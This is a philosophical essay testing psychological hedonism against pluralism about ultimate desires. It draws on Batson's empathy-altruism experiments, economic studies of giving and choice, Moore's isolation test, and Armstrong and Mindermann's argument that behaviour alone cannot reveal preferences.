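Even if people first wanted the items on a long list as means to pleasure, they may now want them for their own sake. Mill's miser first wants money for what it will buy and later wants to possess it. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport developed a general theory from such cases, the functional autonomy of motives. He thought that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A man who once went to sea to earn his living may become a rich banker and still long for the sea. A student may take a subject because the college requires it and remain absorbed in it for life. A craftsman may still finish his work carefully when his living no longer depends on it.

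Allport's theory does not explain why only some means become ends. People carry keys every day for decades but rarely come to value them for their own sake. Perhaps a means becomes an end when it engages a drive the person already has. The craftsman may have enjoyed mastering difficult things since childhood, in which case carpentry is another way for him to pursue an end he already had.

Some of Allport's cases could also be habits. The craftsman may sand the back of a drawer without caring whether it is smooth, just as someone who has moved house may absent-mindedly walk to the old address. One can tell a habit from an aim by putting an obstacle in his way. If his sander breaks and he goes out to borrow another, he is pursuing an aim. The banker's longing for the sea isn't a habit, because he has not been to sea for years.

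Hedonists may reply that each of our present desires, including these, arose from a desire for pleasure. Tilley calls this view genetic hedonism. Garson's reinforcement hedonism holds that pleasure strengthens desires, but not that they all began as desires for pleasure. Genetic hedonism is compatible with pluralism because it concerns where desires come from, not what they are for. The forum post overlooks this distinction when it says that values originate as rules for improving our feelings and "thus are" such rules.

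The distinction applies even when a desire would eventually fade without pleasure. Suppose a doctor convinces the banker that he will now be seasick and miserable on every voyage. If he wanted to sail only for the enjoyment, he should lose interest as soon as he believes the doctor. But he might still go, and lose the desire only after several miserable trips, which would mean that pleasure had sustained the desire without being its aim.

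If people can acquire ends in this way, there may be no single list that is complete for everyone. Most people do not want to be at sea for its own sake, and the banker did not want it when he was a boy. A pluralist could count the banker's longing as a desire for adventure, but the banker might turn down a trip across the desert that offered just as much adventure.

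## Experiments that separate what people want from the good feeling it brings

The doctor's warning about seasickness is a small experiment, because it removes the pleasure the banker expected from the voyage and changes nothing else. Psychologists and economists have tested people's motives in the same way, most often their motives for helping others. If people help only to make themselves feel better, they should stop helping when someone offers them an easier way to feel better.

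Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the reasoning with an office story. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank cannot tell whether she is interested in him or just wants him to take her to a concert, because being nice to him serves both aims. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. She lost interest in Frank once she could get to the concert without him, so he was only a means of getting there. The method works only if the observer has thought of the right rival motive. If Suzie had wanted to make John jealous, Frank would not have found out by testing whether she was after the concert.

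Batson challenged egoism, the view that people ultimately want only some benefit for themselves. Psychological hedonism is a form of egoism, so evidence against egoism is also evidence against hedonism. The people in need in his experiments were strangers. If participants wanted to help them for the strangers' own sake, the extended hedonic proposal is also false, because descendants are the only other people it includes among terminal values.

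### Elaine and the electric shocks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retells a story from John Aubrey's *Brief Lives* about the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. When he was asked why he had given money to a beggar, Hobbes replied that the gift relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's. Batson's best-known experiments test whether relieving one's own distress is the whole motive for helping.

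Batson distinguishes two reactions to someone in need. Personal distress is feeling upset, alarmed or anxious oneself. Empathy, in his sense, is feeling sympathetic, tender or compassionate towards the other person. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces an ultimate desire to help that person. Hobbes's explanation implies that empathy is unpleasant, and that people who feel it help the other person in order to make it stop.

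In 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 women students, one at a time, watch another student called Elaine on what they thought was closed-circuit television. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the procedure. The observers were actually watching a recording, and Elaine was working for the experimenters. They saw her do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. She was visibly in pain, and after her second trial she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to the shocks. The assistant then suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the observer if she was willing.

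The experimenters told some observers that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, which made escape difficult. They told the others that they could leave. To vary empathy, they showed each observer a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Some saw answers much like their own, which tends to increase empathy, and others saw very different ones. The percentages who agreed to take the shocks were:

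| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Observers who had little in common with Elaine behaved as Hobbes's explanation predicts. Most took her place when they would otherwise have had to watch, but most left when they could. Those who felt close to her helped whether or not they could leave.

We can put the two explanations into the decision model. Suppose watching eight more trials would cause an observer 30 units of distress, and taking the shocks herself would cause her 20. If she cares only about her own feelings, she takes the shocks when she would otherwise have to watch, but leaves when she can, since leaving causes her no distress. Now suppose the remaining shocks would cause Elaine 60 units of pain, and the observer gives this pain a weight of ½ in her own utility. Leaving then lowers her utility by ½ × 60 = 30,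 while taking the shocks lowers it by 20, so she takes the shocks even when she could leave.

A later experiment shows that this concern has limits. Batson and his colleagues told observers that the shocks they would have to take were "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those with high empathy tended to leave when they could. In the model, raising the weight of the shocks from 20 to 40 has the same effect, because 40 is more than 30. The result does not favour hedonism, since people can want something as an end and still give it up when other things outweigh it.

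Each of the four groups had only eleven women, so the 91 per cent were ten women and the 18 per cent were two. But Batson and Shaw report more than half a dozen experiments with this design, with consistent results. In one, the person in need was a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and fallen behind in her course. Escape was difficult for participants who expected to see her in class the next week, and easy for those who thought she would be studying at home.

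But people may remain distressed after leaving the room. In the encyclopedia's example, someone whose mother was in serious trouble would hardly expect to stop worrying after walking away from her. Someone who feels close to Elaine may likewise expect to be bothered by the memory of her. Even a perfect hedonist who expects 25 units of distress from that memory will prefer the shocks, at 20 units. Batson's results would then fit both explanations.

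The psychologist Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this possibility in 2009 by also varying whether participants expected to forget the person in need soon afterwards. Participants with high empathy tended to help even when they expected to forget. This is close to the case of the dying mother who would forget her choice, and it is good evidence that fear of a nagging memory does not explain most of the help.

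### Guilt, praise and good news

A person who leaves may also expect other people to think badly of her. To test this, Batson's group had women students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to make a friend. They asked some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to study her writing objectively. Later, the readers had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. For others, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms kept any refusal secret. Readers who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the objective readers did, even when they could refuse in secret.

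Guilt is harder to remove, because people can feel it in private. Batson and his colleagues reasoned that people feel less guilty when they have a good excuse. In one study, they asked students for help using a form that appeared to show how seven other students had responded. People with low empathy helped less when only two of the seven had agreed than when five had. People with high empathy helped about as readily in both cases.

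One version gave people a chance to fail on purpose. Participants could volunteer to take another student's shocks, but only if they passed a qualifying test. The experimenters told some that most students passed and others that most failed. Someone who wants only to avoid guilt should volunteer for the difficult test and then not try, since nobody can blame her for failing. Participants with low empathy did worse when they thought the test was difficult, while those with high empathy did better, apparently because they wanted to pass.

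Testing whether people help in order to feel proud requires a different experiment. A person can feel proud of helping only if she does the helping herself, so Batson's group told some participants that they would be able to save someone from shocks and later told them that the danger had passed by chance. If they had wanted to feel proud, the news should have disappointed them. Instead, those with high empathy felt about as good as if they had helped. Learning that the person would still get the shocks lowered their mood.

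The last experiment cannot exclude a subtler pleasure, the joy of seeing someone else's relief, because that joy does not depend on who provides the help. In two further studies, Batson and his colleagues let people choose between hearing a second interview with a woman in need and hearing from somebody new. Participants were told that experts put her chance of being much better by then at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. People who wanted to share in her joy should have chosen her more often as her chances rose. Participants with high empathy chose her more often than the others did, but they did not choose her more often when her chances were good.

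That is evidence that they were concerned about her, but not quite that they wanted to help, because listening to the interview did nothing for her. A hedonist might say that these listeners wanted to end the discomfort of not knowing how she was. Smith, Keating and Stotland, who proposed the shared-joy explanation in 1989, tested it more directly by varying whether helpers would find out if their help had worked. In their main comparison, people with high empathy helped more whether or not they would find out. But a check on the procedure had failed, so they relied on another analysis of the data, in which empathy made no difference to how much people helped when they would not find out. Batson and Shaw doubt that analysis but have little confidence in the main comparison either.

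### Cialdini's objections

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad, and that people who help are trying to cheer themselves up. They gave students a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so helping could not improve it. Among students with high empathy, those told this helped less. Batson and Shaw reply that the procedure may have distracted the students from the person in need.

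To avoid that problem, Batson's group promised some participants a pleasant experience that would lift their mood whether or not they helped. Anyone who only wanted to stop being sad therefore had no reason to take someone else's shocks. In two studies, participants with high empathy still helped. Cialdini and his colleague Mark Schaller had run a similar experiment and claimed the opposite result, but admitted the evidence was weak. Batson and Shaw think the sadness explanation is probably wrong, but say they may be mistaken.

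Ten years later, Cialdini and his colleagues made a more radical objection. Batson's argument assumes that the helper and the person in need are separate people, but someone who takes another's perspective may stop feeling that they are. To measure this, Cialdini's group asked participants which of several pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best described the relationship, and how far they would use the word "we". In their data, this sense of oneness explained who helped, and empathy explained nothing further.

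The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the tests measure the wrong kind of oneness. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she and the pensioner will be the same person. Someone who picks two overlapping circles does not believe that she and Elaine are the same person, which would be a delusion. She may feel that they are alike or belong together, but people can feel this way about someone and still want that person's good. Batson's group also repeated the comparison after correcting what they saw as faults in the method, and found that empathy did matter.

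The objection is more interesting for the extended proposal than for egoism. A sense of "we" is a common reason for caring about one's family, and Batson and Shaw treat a parent's attachment to a child as the model for other attachments. They think this attachment can extend to adopted children, friends, pets and people who seem similar to us. If so, much of our concern for others may come from parental concern, but it is not limited to descendants.

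### What Batson has not excluded

Batson drew on about thirty experiments from 1978 to 2008, according to a Global Dashboard review of his 2011 book. He concluded, quoting Sherlock Holmes, that once we have eliminated the impossible we must accept what remains. But this reasoning is reliable only if the true explanation is among those considered. Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, are hopeful about this research but still find the evidence inconclusive, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of their chapter.

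The encyclopedia entry by Stich, Doris and others gives an example of a self-interested explanation that hasn't been tested. Many people believe that God punishes those who ignore the needy, and that God knows what they do even when sealed envelopes hide it from Janet and the experimenter. If they also think God is especially displeased when they turn away from someone they feel empathy for, fear of punishment would explain why they help in private. A first test would be to check whether committed atheists behave differently. If atheists with high empathy also took Elaine's shocks when they could leave, fear of God could not explain their choice.

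Batson also has to exclude motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic. Some participants may have helped because they wanted to be fair, or to follow a rule they had learned, such as "help people who are hurt". According to the encyclopedia, defenders of altruism have hardly begun to test for such motives. This is a serious gap in the case for altruism, but it doesn't support hedonism. A woman who takes the shocks because she ultimately wants to do her duty is not doing it for her own pleasure or her descendants' pleasure.

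Some helping may have no aim. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett suggested in 2015 that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping has brought them rewards before, or from dispositions that helped their ancestors to reproduce. Habit could explain why someone holds a door open without thinking, but it is less likely to explain why people tried harder on the qualifying test when it was difficult, since they were adjusting their effort to get a result.

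Very young children are useful here because they have had less time to learn what they can gain by helping. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about 18 months would leave a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped. They did so without being asked or rewarded, and there is some evidence that rewarding children made them less keen to help, which is hard to explain if they were helping for the reward. But the children may have been hoping for a smile, and nobody has tested toddlers for hidden motives as thoroughly as Batson tested students.

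Batson's experiments were also small, so their results may not hold up. In 2018, William McAuliffe and his colleagues publicly registered their plans, then studied 680 people online and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. This confirms Batson's starting point but not his conclusion, because hedonists also expect empathetic people to help. The study also suggested that Batson's instruction to imagine another person's feelings does little to increase empathy, while his instruction to stay objective lowers it. If so, the "high-empathy" readers of Janet's notes were reacting much as people normally do.

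*Exercising for the Pleasure and for the Pain of It* (Murphy and Eaves, 2016) notes that some psychologists regard psychological hedonism as unfalsifiable. Batson's work suggests that particular versions of it can be falsified. One version, that people with high empathy help in order to escape an unpleasant sight, led to a definite prediction that turned out to be false. Hedonists can always suggest another feeling as the motive, but each suggestion has to explain why people helped in secret, when they had an excuse not to, and when they could expect their mood to improve anyway.

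### Books for a child

Economists call the pleasure of giving "warm glow", and separate it from concern for the recipient by changing how much other people give. Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie did this in *Why Do People Give?* (2017). Students at the University of Pittsburgh received money to keep or spend on books for a particular child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation also gave a fixed sum for the child, and the students knew no one else would contribute.

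Suppose a student has $46 and the foundation gives the child $4. She gives $20, so the child gets $24. The experimenters now move $6 from her to the foundation, leaving her with $40 and raising the foundation's gift to $10. If she cares only about what she and the child end up with, she will give $14, because the child still gets $24 and she keeps $26. If she gives for the warm glow, she has no reason to cut her gift so much, because the foundation's gift gives her no glow.

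The students cut their gifts by almost the full $6 when the foundation gave little, but by less when it gave a lot. This suggests that warm glow motivated some of the giving once the child was well provided for. The economists concluded that warm glow was weak and that most of the giving came from concern for what the child received.

A hedonist can accept all of this, because the students may have wanted the comfort of thinking that the child had enough books. That comfort does not depend on who paid for them, as with parents' gifts to their grown-up children. The experiment therefore counts against only the pleasure of being the giver as a motive. A further test would have to let students choose between the child having the books and their own belief that the child has them.

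Other people seem to give for the good feeling it brings. In a 2008 experiment by Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman, a charity received the same total whatever participants did, because the experimenters reduced their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave. About 57 per cent still gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of their money. Some may have misunderstood the arrangement or felt that they ought to give. But the result is a good reason not to conclude that people want to help just because they give.

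### Choosing the less happy option

Researchers can ask people which option they expect to make them happier and which they would choose, instead of looking for a hidden pleasure behind each choice. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones did this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), questioning about 2,700 Americans, including patients in a doctor's waiting room, people reached by telephone and students at Cornell. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours' sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but has awkward hours and leaves time for only six.

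The two answers agreed about 83 per cent of the time. Hedonists would expect that, but so would pluralists, because people usually enjoy getting what they want. The disagreements are more informative. Carelessness alone should have produced about as many in one direction as in the other, but in some scenarios one direction was more common. For example, more people said they would choose the well-paid job than thought it would make them happier.

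A hedonist may reply that these people took "happier" to mean cheerful from day to day, and chose the salary for the pleasures it would buy later. The economists partly anticipated this by asking about happiness in several ways, including satisfaction with life as a whole, and still found that some choices differed from what people thought would make them happier. Mill could add that people often choose a nearer pleasure over a greater one, though losing sleep for money looks more like the opposite mistake, giving up a nearer pleasure for later ones. A more serious weakness is that the choices were hypothetical.

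The same four economists later surveyed 561 medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, in a national system that would assign them a post. The students also said how happy they expected to be at each hospital. Prestige and other features affected their rankings and their expected happiness to different degrees, so the earlier result was not just a product of hypothetical choices.

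In the 2012 survey, the economists also looked for what else predicted choices after accounting for expected happiness. One factor was the happiness of the respondent's family, which counts against psychological hedonism but fits the extended proposal, at least so far as "family" meant children and not husbands or parents. Other factors were a sense of purpose, control over one's life and social status, none of which is on the extended list. Defenders of the extended proposal have to say that people wanted these things for some pleasure they had left out when they predicted how happy they would be.

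### Paying to spare a stranger pain

In *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (2014), Molly Crockett and her colleagues in London measured what people would pay to prevent pain. They put 160 people in anonymous pairs whose members never met. One member of each pair, the decider, made a long series of choices between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the decider, but the shocks went to the decider in some choices and to the other person in the rest. The experimenters carried out one of the choices.

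On average, deciders gave up about 20 pence to spare themselves a shock and about 30 pence to spare the stranger a shock. They also wanted more money to add shocks for the stranger than for themselves. Taken literally, the 20 and 30 pence figures mean that deciders weighted a stranger's pain 1.5 times as heavily as their own.

The number is probably too high to be a measure of affection. Few of these people would have handed a stranger more than half of their money in the street. They may have minded *causing* the pain, or profiting from it, more than they minded the pain itself. Hedonists will say the deciders were paying to avoid guilt, a natural explanation since each would know that he had hurt someone for a few pence. But he may also have thought it wrong to do so, and wanted to avoid doing wrong rather than feeling guilty.

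Excuses like those in Batson's experiments could help separate these explanations. If the experimenters told deciders that most people take the money, those who were paying to avoid guilt should let the stranger receive more shocks. Those who thought taking the money was wrong would have less reason to change their minds. Adding descendants to the proposal doesn't help explain the payments in either case. The extended proposal still gives the stranger's pain no weight of its own, so it has to explain the payments by the decider's feelings, just as ordinary hedonism does.

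### Shocks for the sake of an answer

People will also risk pain to find something out. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan individually left 54 students with novelty pens to pass the time. For some students, labels showed which pens would give a shock when clicked, while the others knew only that each pen might. The students who did not know clicked more pens, although all they could gain was learning which ones gave shocks.

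Johnny Lau and his colleagues (2020) showed volunteers videos of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the solutions. The volunteers could then gamble for a chance to learn how each trick worked, but if they lost, they could expect an electric shock. The more curious they were, the more willing they were to gamble. Hungry volunteers took similar gambles for food, and both kinds of decision involved activity in some of the same parts of the brain.

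The best hedonist explanation is that curiosity is uncomfortable, like an itch, and that relief is worth a mild shock. The pleasure of seeing how a trick works may add to the reward, and boredom may also have played a part in the pen experiment. The comparison with hunger also suggests that curiosity can pull people the way addiction does. That would be a problem for hedonists, but only weak evidence that people value knowledge on reflection.

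In another of Hsee and Ruan's experiments, fewer people chose to satisfy their curiosity when they were first asked to predict how they would feel. It seems that those who weren't asked had not considered their expected feelings, or at least not carefully. But predicting also changed some people's choices, as one would expect if they cared more about feeling well than about the answer. Stronger evidence of an end besides pleasure would come from people like the woman searching for her brother's murderer, who would refuse a painless way to stop wondering. If such people exist, they are as much a problem for the extended proposal as for psychological hedonism, because the answers people want, such as how a magic trick works, may make no difference to anyone's children.

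### Mood and the next activity

The best evidence for hedonism comes from daily life. In *Hedonism and the Choice of Everyday Activities* (2016), Maxime Taquet and his colleagues used a smartphone app to ask more than 28,000 people how they felt and what they were doing, at random moments over an average of 27 days. They then checked whether a person's mood at one moment predicted what that person was doing later.

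People who felt bad were more likely to turn next to something that tends to improve mood, such as sport, while people who felt good were more likely to turn to something useful but less pleasant, such as housework. Taquet and his colleagues suggest that people use their good moods to get through unpleasant tasks, giving up a little happiness now for more later.

These results are strong evidence that feelings help guide what people do in an ordinary week, but they fit Bentham's version of hedonism less well than they may seem to. If an hour of tennis would add 5 units of pleasure to a woman's total whether she starts out sad or cheerful, her mood beforehand should not affect whether she plays. Her mood should matter only if it changes how much she will enjoy the game. It may do so, just as hunger changes how much people enjoy food, but then the hedonist needs evidence about enjoyment as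 well as mood.

The study also recorded moods and activities without trying to change either. A cheerful person may do the housework because she has more energy, or because a good mood lets her attend to other things she cares about. Batson had to offer his students another way to feel better to find out whether that was what they wanted. The application measured only each person's own mood, so we can't tell from its data whether a father who washes up when cheerful does it for the sake of a pleasant evening later, for his children, or because he wants a clean kitchen.

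## How to test a whole list, and what no test can settle

Batson and the economists tested one motive at a time, such as the wish to stop watching someone suffer. The extended hedonic proposal is meant to list everything a person ultimately wants, so testing it requires checking first that people want each item on the list for its own sake, and then that they want nothing else for its own sake.

Before testing the list, a defender of the proposal should say whether "pleasure" includes pride and whether "descendants" includes adopted children. Otherwise they can explain away any awkward result by broadening the meaning of a word.

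### Testing each item

To test an item, we write down everything a person expects it to lead to, imagine that none of this will follow, and ask whether she still wants it.

When Ruth is in pain, she usually loses sleep, work and peace of mind. Suppose a dentist can repair her tooth either painlessly or with ten minutes of agony. The tooth will be equally sound either way, and a drug will erase her memory of the visit. If she would still pay £20 for the painless treatment, as nearly everyone would, she wants to avoid pain for its own sake.

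To test pleasure, we can offer someone an hour of delight that they will forget and that will leave them no healthier or kinder. Most people would probably accept, though less eagerly than if they could remember it. A person who refused might want pleasures only for the memories, but enjoying a memory is itself a pleasure, so pleasure would stay on the list.

To test Ruth's concern for her children, we have to remove everything their happiness does for her, as in the case of the dying mother who will never learn how her son is doing. We also have to remove what it does for other people, because a happy son may be a better husband, and Ruth may care about his wife.

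*How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) gives counterexamples to several simple tests for telling ends from means, including the idea that people accept substitutes for means but not for ends. Tenen imagines a woman, Candace, who loses a ring that her partner's grandmother had given to her partner. Candace cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, yet no other ring will do. Conversely, someone can want a pleasure for its own sake and happily accept another just like it.

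Strong emotion is not a reliable sign of a terminal value either. A man whose car breaks down just after a repair may slam the bonnet and scowl at it, even if he wants the car only for transport and has another one at home.

### Comparing two futures

Suppose all four items pass. To find out whether anything is missing, we can offer Ruth two futures in which she and her descendants have exactly the same feelings. If her own balance of pleasure over pain is 50, each child's is 40, and she gives each child's balance a weight of ½, the proposal scores both futures at 50 + ½(40 + 40) = 90. She should be indifferent between them, whatever else differs. Here are three pairs to try:

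- Ruth has spent thirty years working out how bees find their way home. In future A her theory is true. In future B it is false, and nobody ever finds out.
- In future A, a thousand strangers on another continent are well. In future B, a disease keeps them in pain for a year, and nobody in Ruth's family hears of it.
- Ruth promised a dying friend that she would have his ashes scattered at sea, and she paid a firm to do it. In future A the firm does so. In future B it throws the ashes in a skip and sends her a false certificate.

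In each case, Ruth will forget that she had a choice. She might pick future A merely because she gives up nothing by doing so, which was the difficulty with Rowland's version of the experience machine. So we add one headache to future A, worth one unit of pain. A now scores 89 and B scores 90, so the proposal implies that she will choose B.

No one has run this test, but most people would probably accept a headache to spare a thousand strangers a year of pain. Crockett's volunteers gave up money to spare one stranger a shock. Fewer people might accept the headache for the bees or the ashes.

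A hedonist can reply, as with the dying mother, that a moment of guilt while choosing might be worse than the headache. We can avoid this by removing the choice. Suppose a coin has already settled which future will happen, and she will forget the matter before she could learn the result. We then ask how she hopes the coin fell. Her family will feel the same either way, so if she cared only about their feelings and her own, she would have nothing to hope for. The hedonist may say that it is more pleasant to hope that the strangers are well, which may be true, but she is still hoping for their health.

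The futures must match on every item. If Ruth believes that her dead friend is watching and will one day reproach her, she expects to feel worse in the future where the firm throws his ashes away, so we would have to ask her to imagine that he will never reproach her. If she thinks only that he would be hurt, the futures still match, because he is not one of her descendants.

If Ruth accepts the headache for the strangers, her list is incomplete, but we do not yet know what to add. She may want people not to suffer, or she may think it unfair that these people suffer when others do not. We could ask again about strangers who caught the disease through their own recklessness. If she now refuses the headache, she probably cares about fairness or what people deserve. We then add the new item and look for pairs of futures that match on every item in the longer list.

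One such preference shows that the list is incomplete for Ruth, but no number of indifferent answers can show that it is complete, because other pairs remain untried. What Ruth's answer shows about everyone else depends on what the hedonist claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether psychological hedonism is a contingent claim about human psychology, a law of our nature, or a necessary truth about all possible motives. If it is a necessary truth, a merely possible creature with some other end would refute it. If it is a claim about all actual humans, one real person with some other end would refute it. A defender who claims only that it is true of most people would need evidence from a large sample.

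### Moore's isolation test

Philosophers have a similar test for what is good in itself. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore asks us to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and judge whether it would still be good. He thought this would prevent two mistakes.

The first mistake is to treat something as good in itself because we cannot do without it. Moore's example is freedom. Perhaps nothing very good can exist in this world without it, but he thought it had no value of its own.

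The second mistake is to assume that if one part of a whole is worthless by itself, all the value must lie in the other parts. Moore's principle of organic unities holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose the pleasure of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth 1 without any awareness of the notes, awareness of the notes would be worth 0 without any pleasure, and the two together are worth 20. A hedonist who notices the 0 may conclude that the pleasure accounts for all 20. But the pleasure is worth only 1 by itself, so most of the value depends on having both.

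The same mistake can spoil the test of a single item. Ruth may find that knowledge without any joy does not appeal to her, and conclude that she does not want knowledge for its own sake. Yet she may prefer a future with joy and knowledge to one with the same joy but no knowledge. Comparing those two futures can reveal this preference because the joy is the same in both.

Moore compared whole worlds in this way too. Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". In his chapter on hedonism, Moore asked us to imagine one world with the most beautiful mountains, sunsets and stars we can think of, and another that is one heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, even if no one could ever see either.

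Moore was asking what is good, but we can turn his case into a test of motives by asking whether someone would accept a headache to make the beautiful world exist. Anyone who would accept it for the sake of the beauty has an end that is not on the extended list. But it is hard to imagine a sunset without imagining oneself looking at it, so the pleasure of the view may affect the answer.

In his most careful comparison, Moore imagines a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it unreal. He thinks this universe would be much worse than one in which the scenery and company were real. He sees two ways the comparison could mislead us. False beliefs usually lead to disappointment, so he makes the illusion permanent and complete. The second universe may also be better simply because it contains admirable people as well as someone who admires them.

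To deal with this second problem, Moore considers someone who only imagines beautiful things, without believing in them, although they happen to exist. He judges this worse than knowing that they exist. But that comparison changes whether the person has a belief at all, so it does not isolate the value of having a *true* one. A better case of his is a man who loves someone who really exists, but the qualities he loves, though exactly like hers, are not actually hers. He has his belief and his feelings, and an admirable woman exists, but she is not the object of his affection. Moore thinks something is still lacking. If Ruth agrees, and would put up with a headache to love the actual person, she wants more than the feelings of love.

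### Asking which attitude fits

The isolation test does not work well for things that people value because of their relation to something else. Tenen mentions family heirlooms, which several philosophers believe people value partly for their own sake. People cherish a grandmother's ring in a way they wouldn't cherish a digital photograph of her, although both remind them of her. But in a universe containing only the ring, there would be no grandmother, and the ring would be just a piece of metal.

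The extended proposal has the same problem. A mother may give her own son's happiness more weight than a stranger's because he is hers. If we imagine his happiness existing alone, it is no longer the happiness of anyone's son. The isolation test could show that happiness is good, but not why she gives his more weight.

Tenen contrasts the isolation test with a method that asks whether someone has good reason to value a thing for its own sake. A grandson can have good reason to cherish the ring because it was his grandmother's, so this method doesn't require us to consider the ring apart from its history. The method suits fitting-attitude theories of value. In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way credit the philosophers Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing with the basic idea that for something to be good is for it to be fitting to value it. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's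 *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a lovable person is someone it is fitting to love, not just someone people do or could love.

Some reasons for wanting a thing don't show that it is worth wanting. If a millionaire offered you a fortune to want a saucer of mud for its own sake, you would have an excellent reason to want it, but the mud would be no better. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reverse case, in which wanting happiness makes people less likely to get it. They then have a reason not to want happiness, but it is no less desirable. McHugh and Way try to avoid the problem by treating fittingness as basic instead of defining it as having sufficient reason. Someone applying the method still has to judge which reasons are of the right kind.

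Asking what attitude fits a thing is a good way to argue that it is valuable, but the answer is weak evidence of what people want. One grandson may agree that the ring deserves to be cherished and sell it the next day, while another may cherish it but think he is being sentimental. To learn their motives, we still have to ask what each would give up to keep the ring, and why.

### When a result counts as evidence

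A result supports one theory over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Suppose a psychologist thinks the extended proposal and pluralism are equally likely, and tests them by seeing whether a man will sit up all night with his sick nephew. Under the proposal, the probability that he will is 0.7, because he would feel guilty if he went to bed. Under pluralism it is 0.8, because he may also care about the boy for the boy's own sake. If he sits up, the odds of the proposal to pluralism go from 1 : 1 to 0.7 : 0.8. The probability of the proposal falls to 0.7 / 1.5, or about 47 per cent, and that of pluralism rises to about 53 per cent.

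If he had gone to bed, the odds would have been 0.3 to 0.2, and the probability of the proposal would have risen to 60 per cent. Even if pluralism were true, the evidence would often favour the proposal. The psychologist would typically need to observe well over a hundred such uncles before the probability of pluralism reached 95 per cent.

Now suppose she finds a test with a result that has a probability of 0.05 if the proposal is true and 0.9 if pluralism is true. If that result occurs, the odds become 1 to 18, and the probability of pluralism rises to about 95 per cent after one observation. The artificial cases are worth the trouble because they can produce results like this. Parents who feed their children and friends who keep promises are common, but both theories predict them, so observing them does little to change the odds.

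People have to state their probabilities before they see the result. If a hedonist gave Ruth a 5 per cent chance of accepting the headache and she accepts it, he cannot then explain her choice by hidden guilt and claim that he expected it. He may add hidden guilt to his theory, but he then has to say where else it should show up and test that too. Even honest hedonists may disagree about the probability, because the proposal does not specify how much guilt people feel.

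### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a complete record of what someone does would not reveal what he wants. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, is about whether a computer could learn people's goals by watching them.

Suppose that every evening a father can either help his daughter with her homework or hide her books. The table scores each action by how well it serves two opposite goals.

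| | Goal: she does well | Goal: she does badly |
|---|---|---|
| He helps her | +1 | −1 |
| He hides her books | −1 | +1 |

A father who wants his daughter to do well, and always chooses the action that best serves that goal, will help her. A father who wants her to do badly, but always chooses the action that serves his goal worst, will also help her. The second father is as bad as possible at pursuing his goal, but both behave identically every evening, so watching them for longer won't show which goal either one has.

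This is true of any goal. Let R be a person's goal and p his way of turning goals into actions, including all his skills and biases, so that his behaviour is p(R). Let −p be the reverse way of acting, which does with each goal what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Reversing both the goal and the competence leaves the behaviour unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann show that *any* goal fits any behaviour if we assume the right pattern of mistakes. A third father might have no goal at all and help out of routine.

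Nobody believes in the perfect failure, but disputes about hedonism often involve a milder form of the same problem. A woman who refuses the experience machine may want contact with reality, or she may want only pleasure and choose badly because she fears losing what she has. A soldier who dies for his comrades may value their lives, or he may be a hedonist who overestimated how guilty he would feel for letting them die. In each case, a defender of hedonism can still claim that the person's goal was pleasure by assuming that the person made a mistake.

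Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by program length, following Kolmogorov. An explanation in which a father competently pursues his goals needs little more than two minus signs to become one in which he has the opposite goals and always fails at them, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations, such as that a person's only goal is to do exactly what he does, are simpler than any realistic one.

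A realistic explanation has to include much about human error. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to say how far such numbers distort each choice. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and that they have argued, but not proved, that realistic explanations are complex. Even so, their work weakens the old argument that hedonism is probably true because it is simple.

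Evolution doesn't settle the matter either, because natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that wanted to starve but always ate anyway would survive as well as one that wanted to eat.

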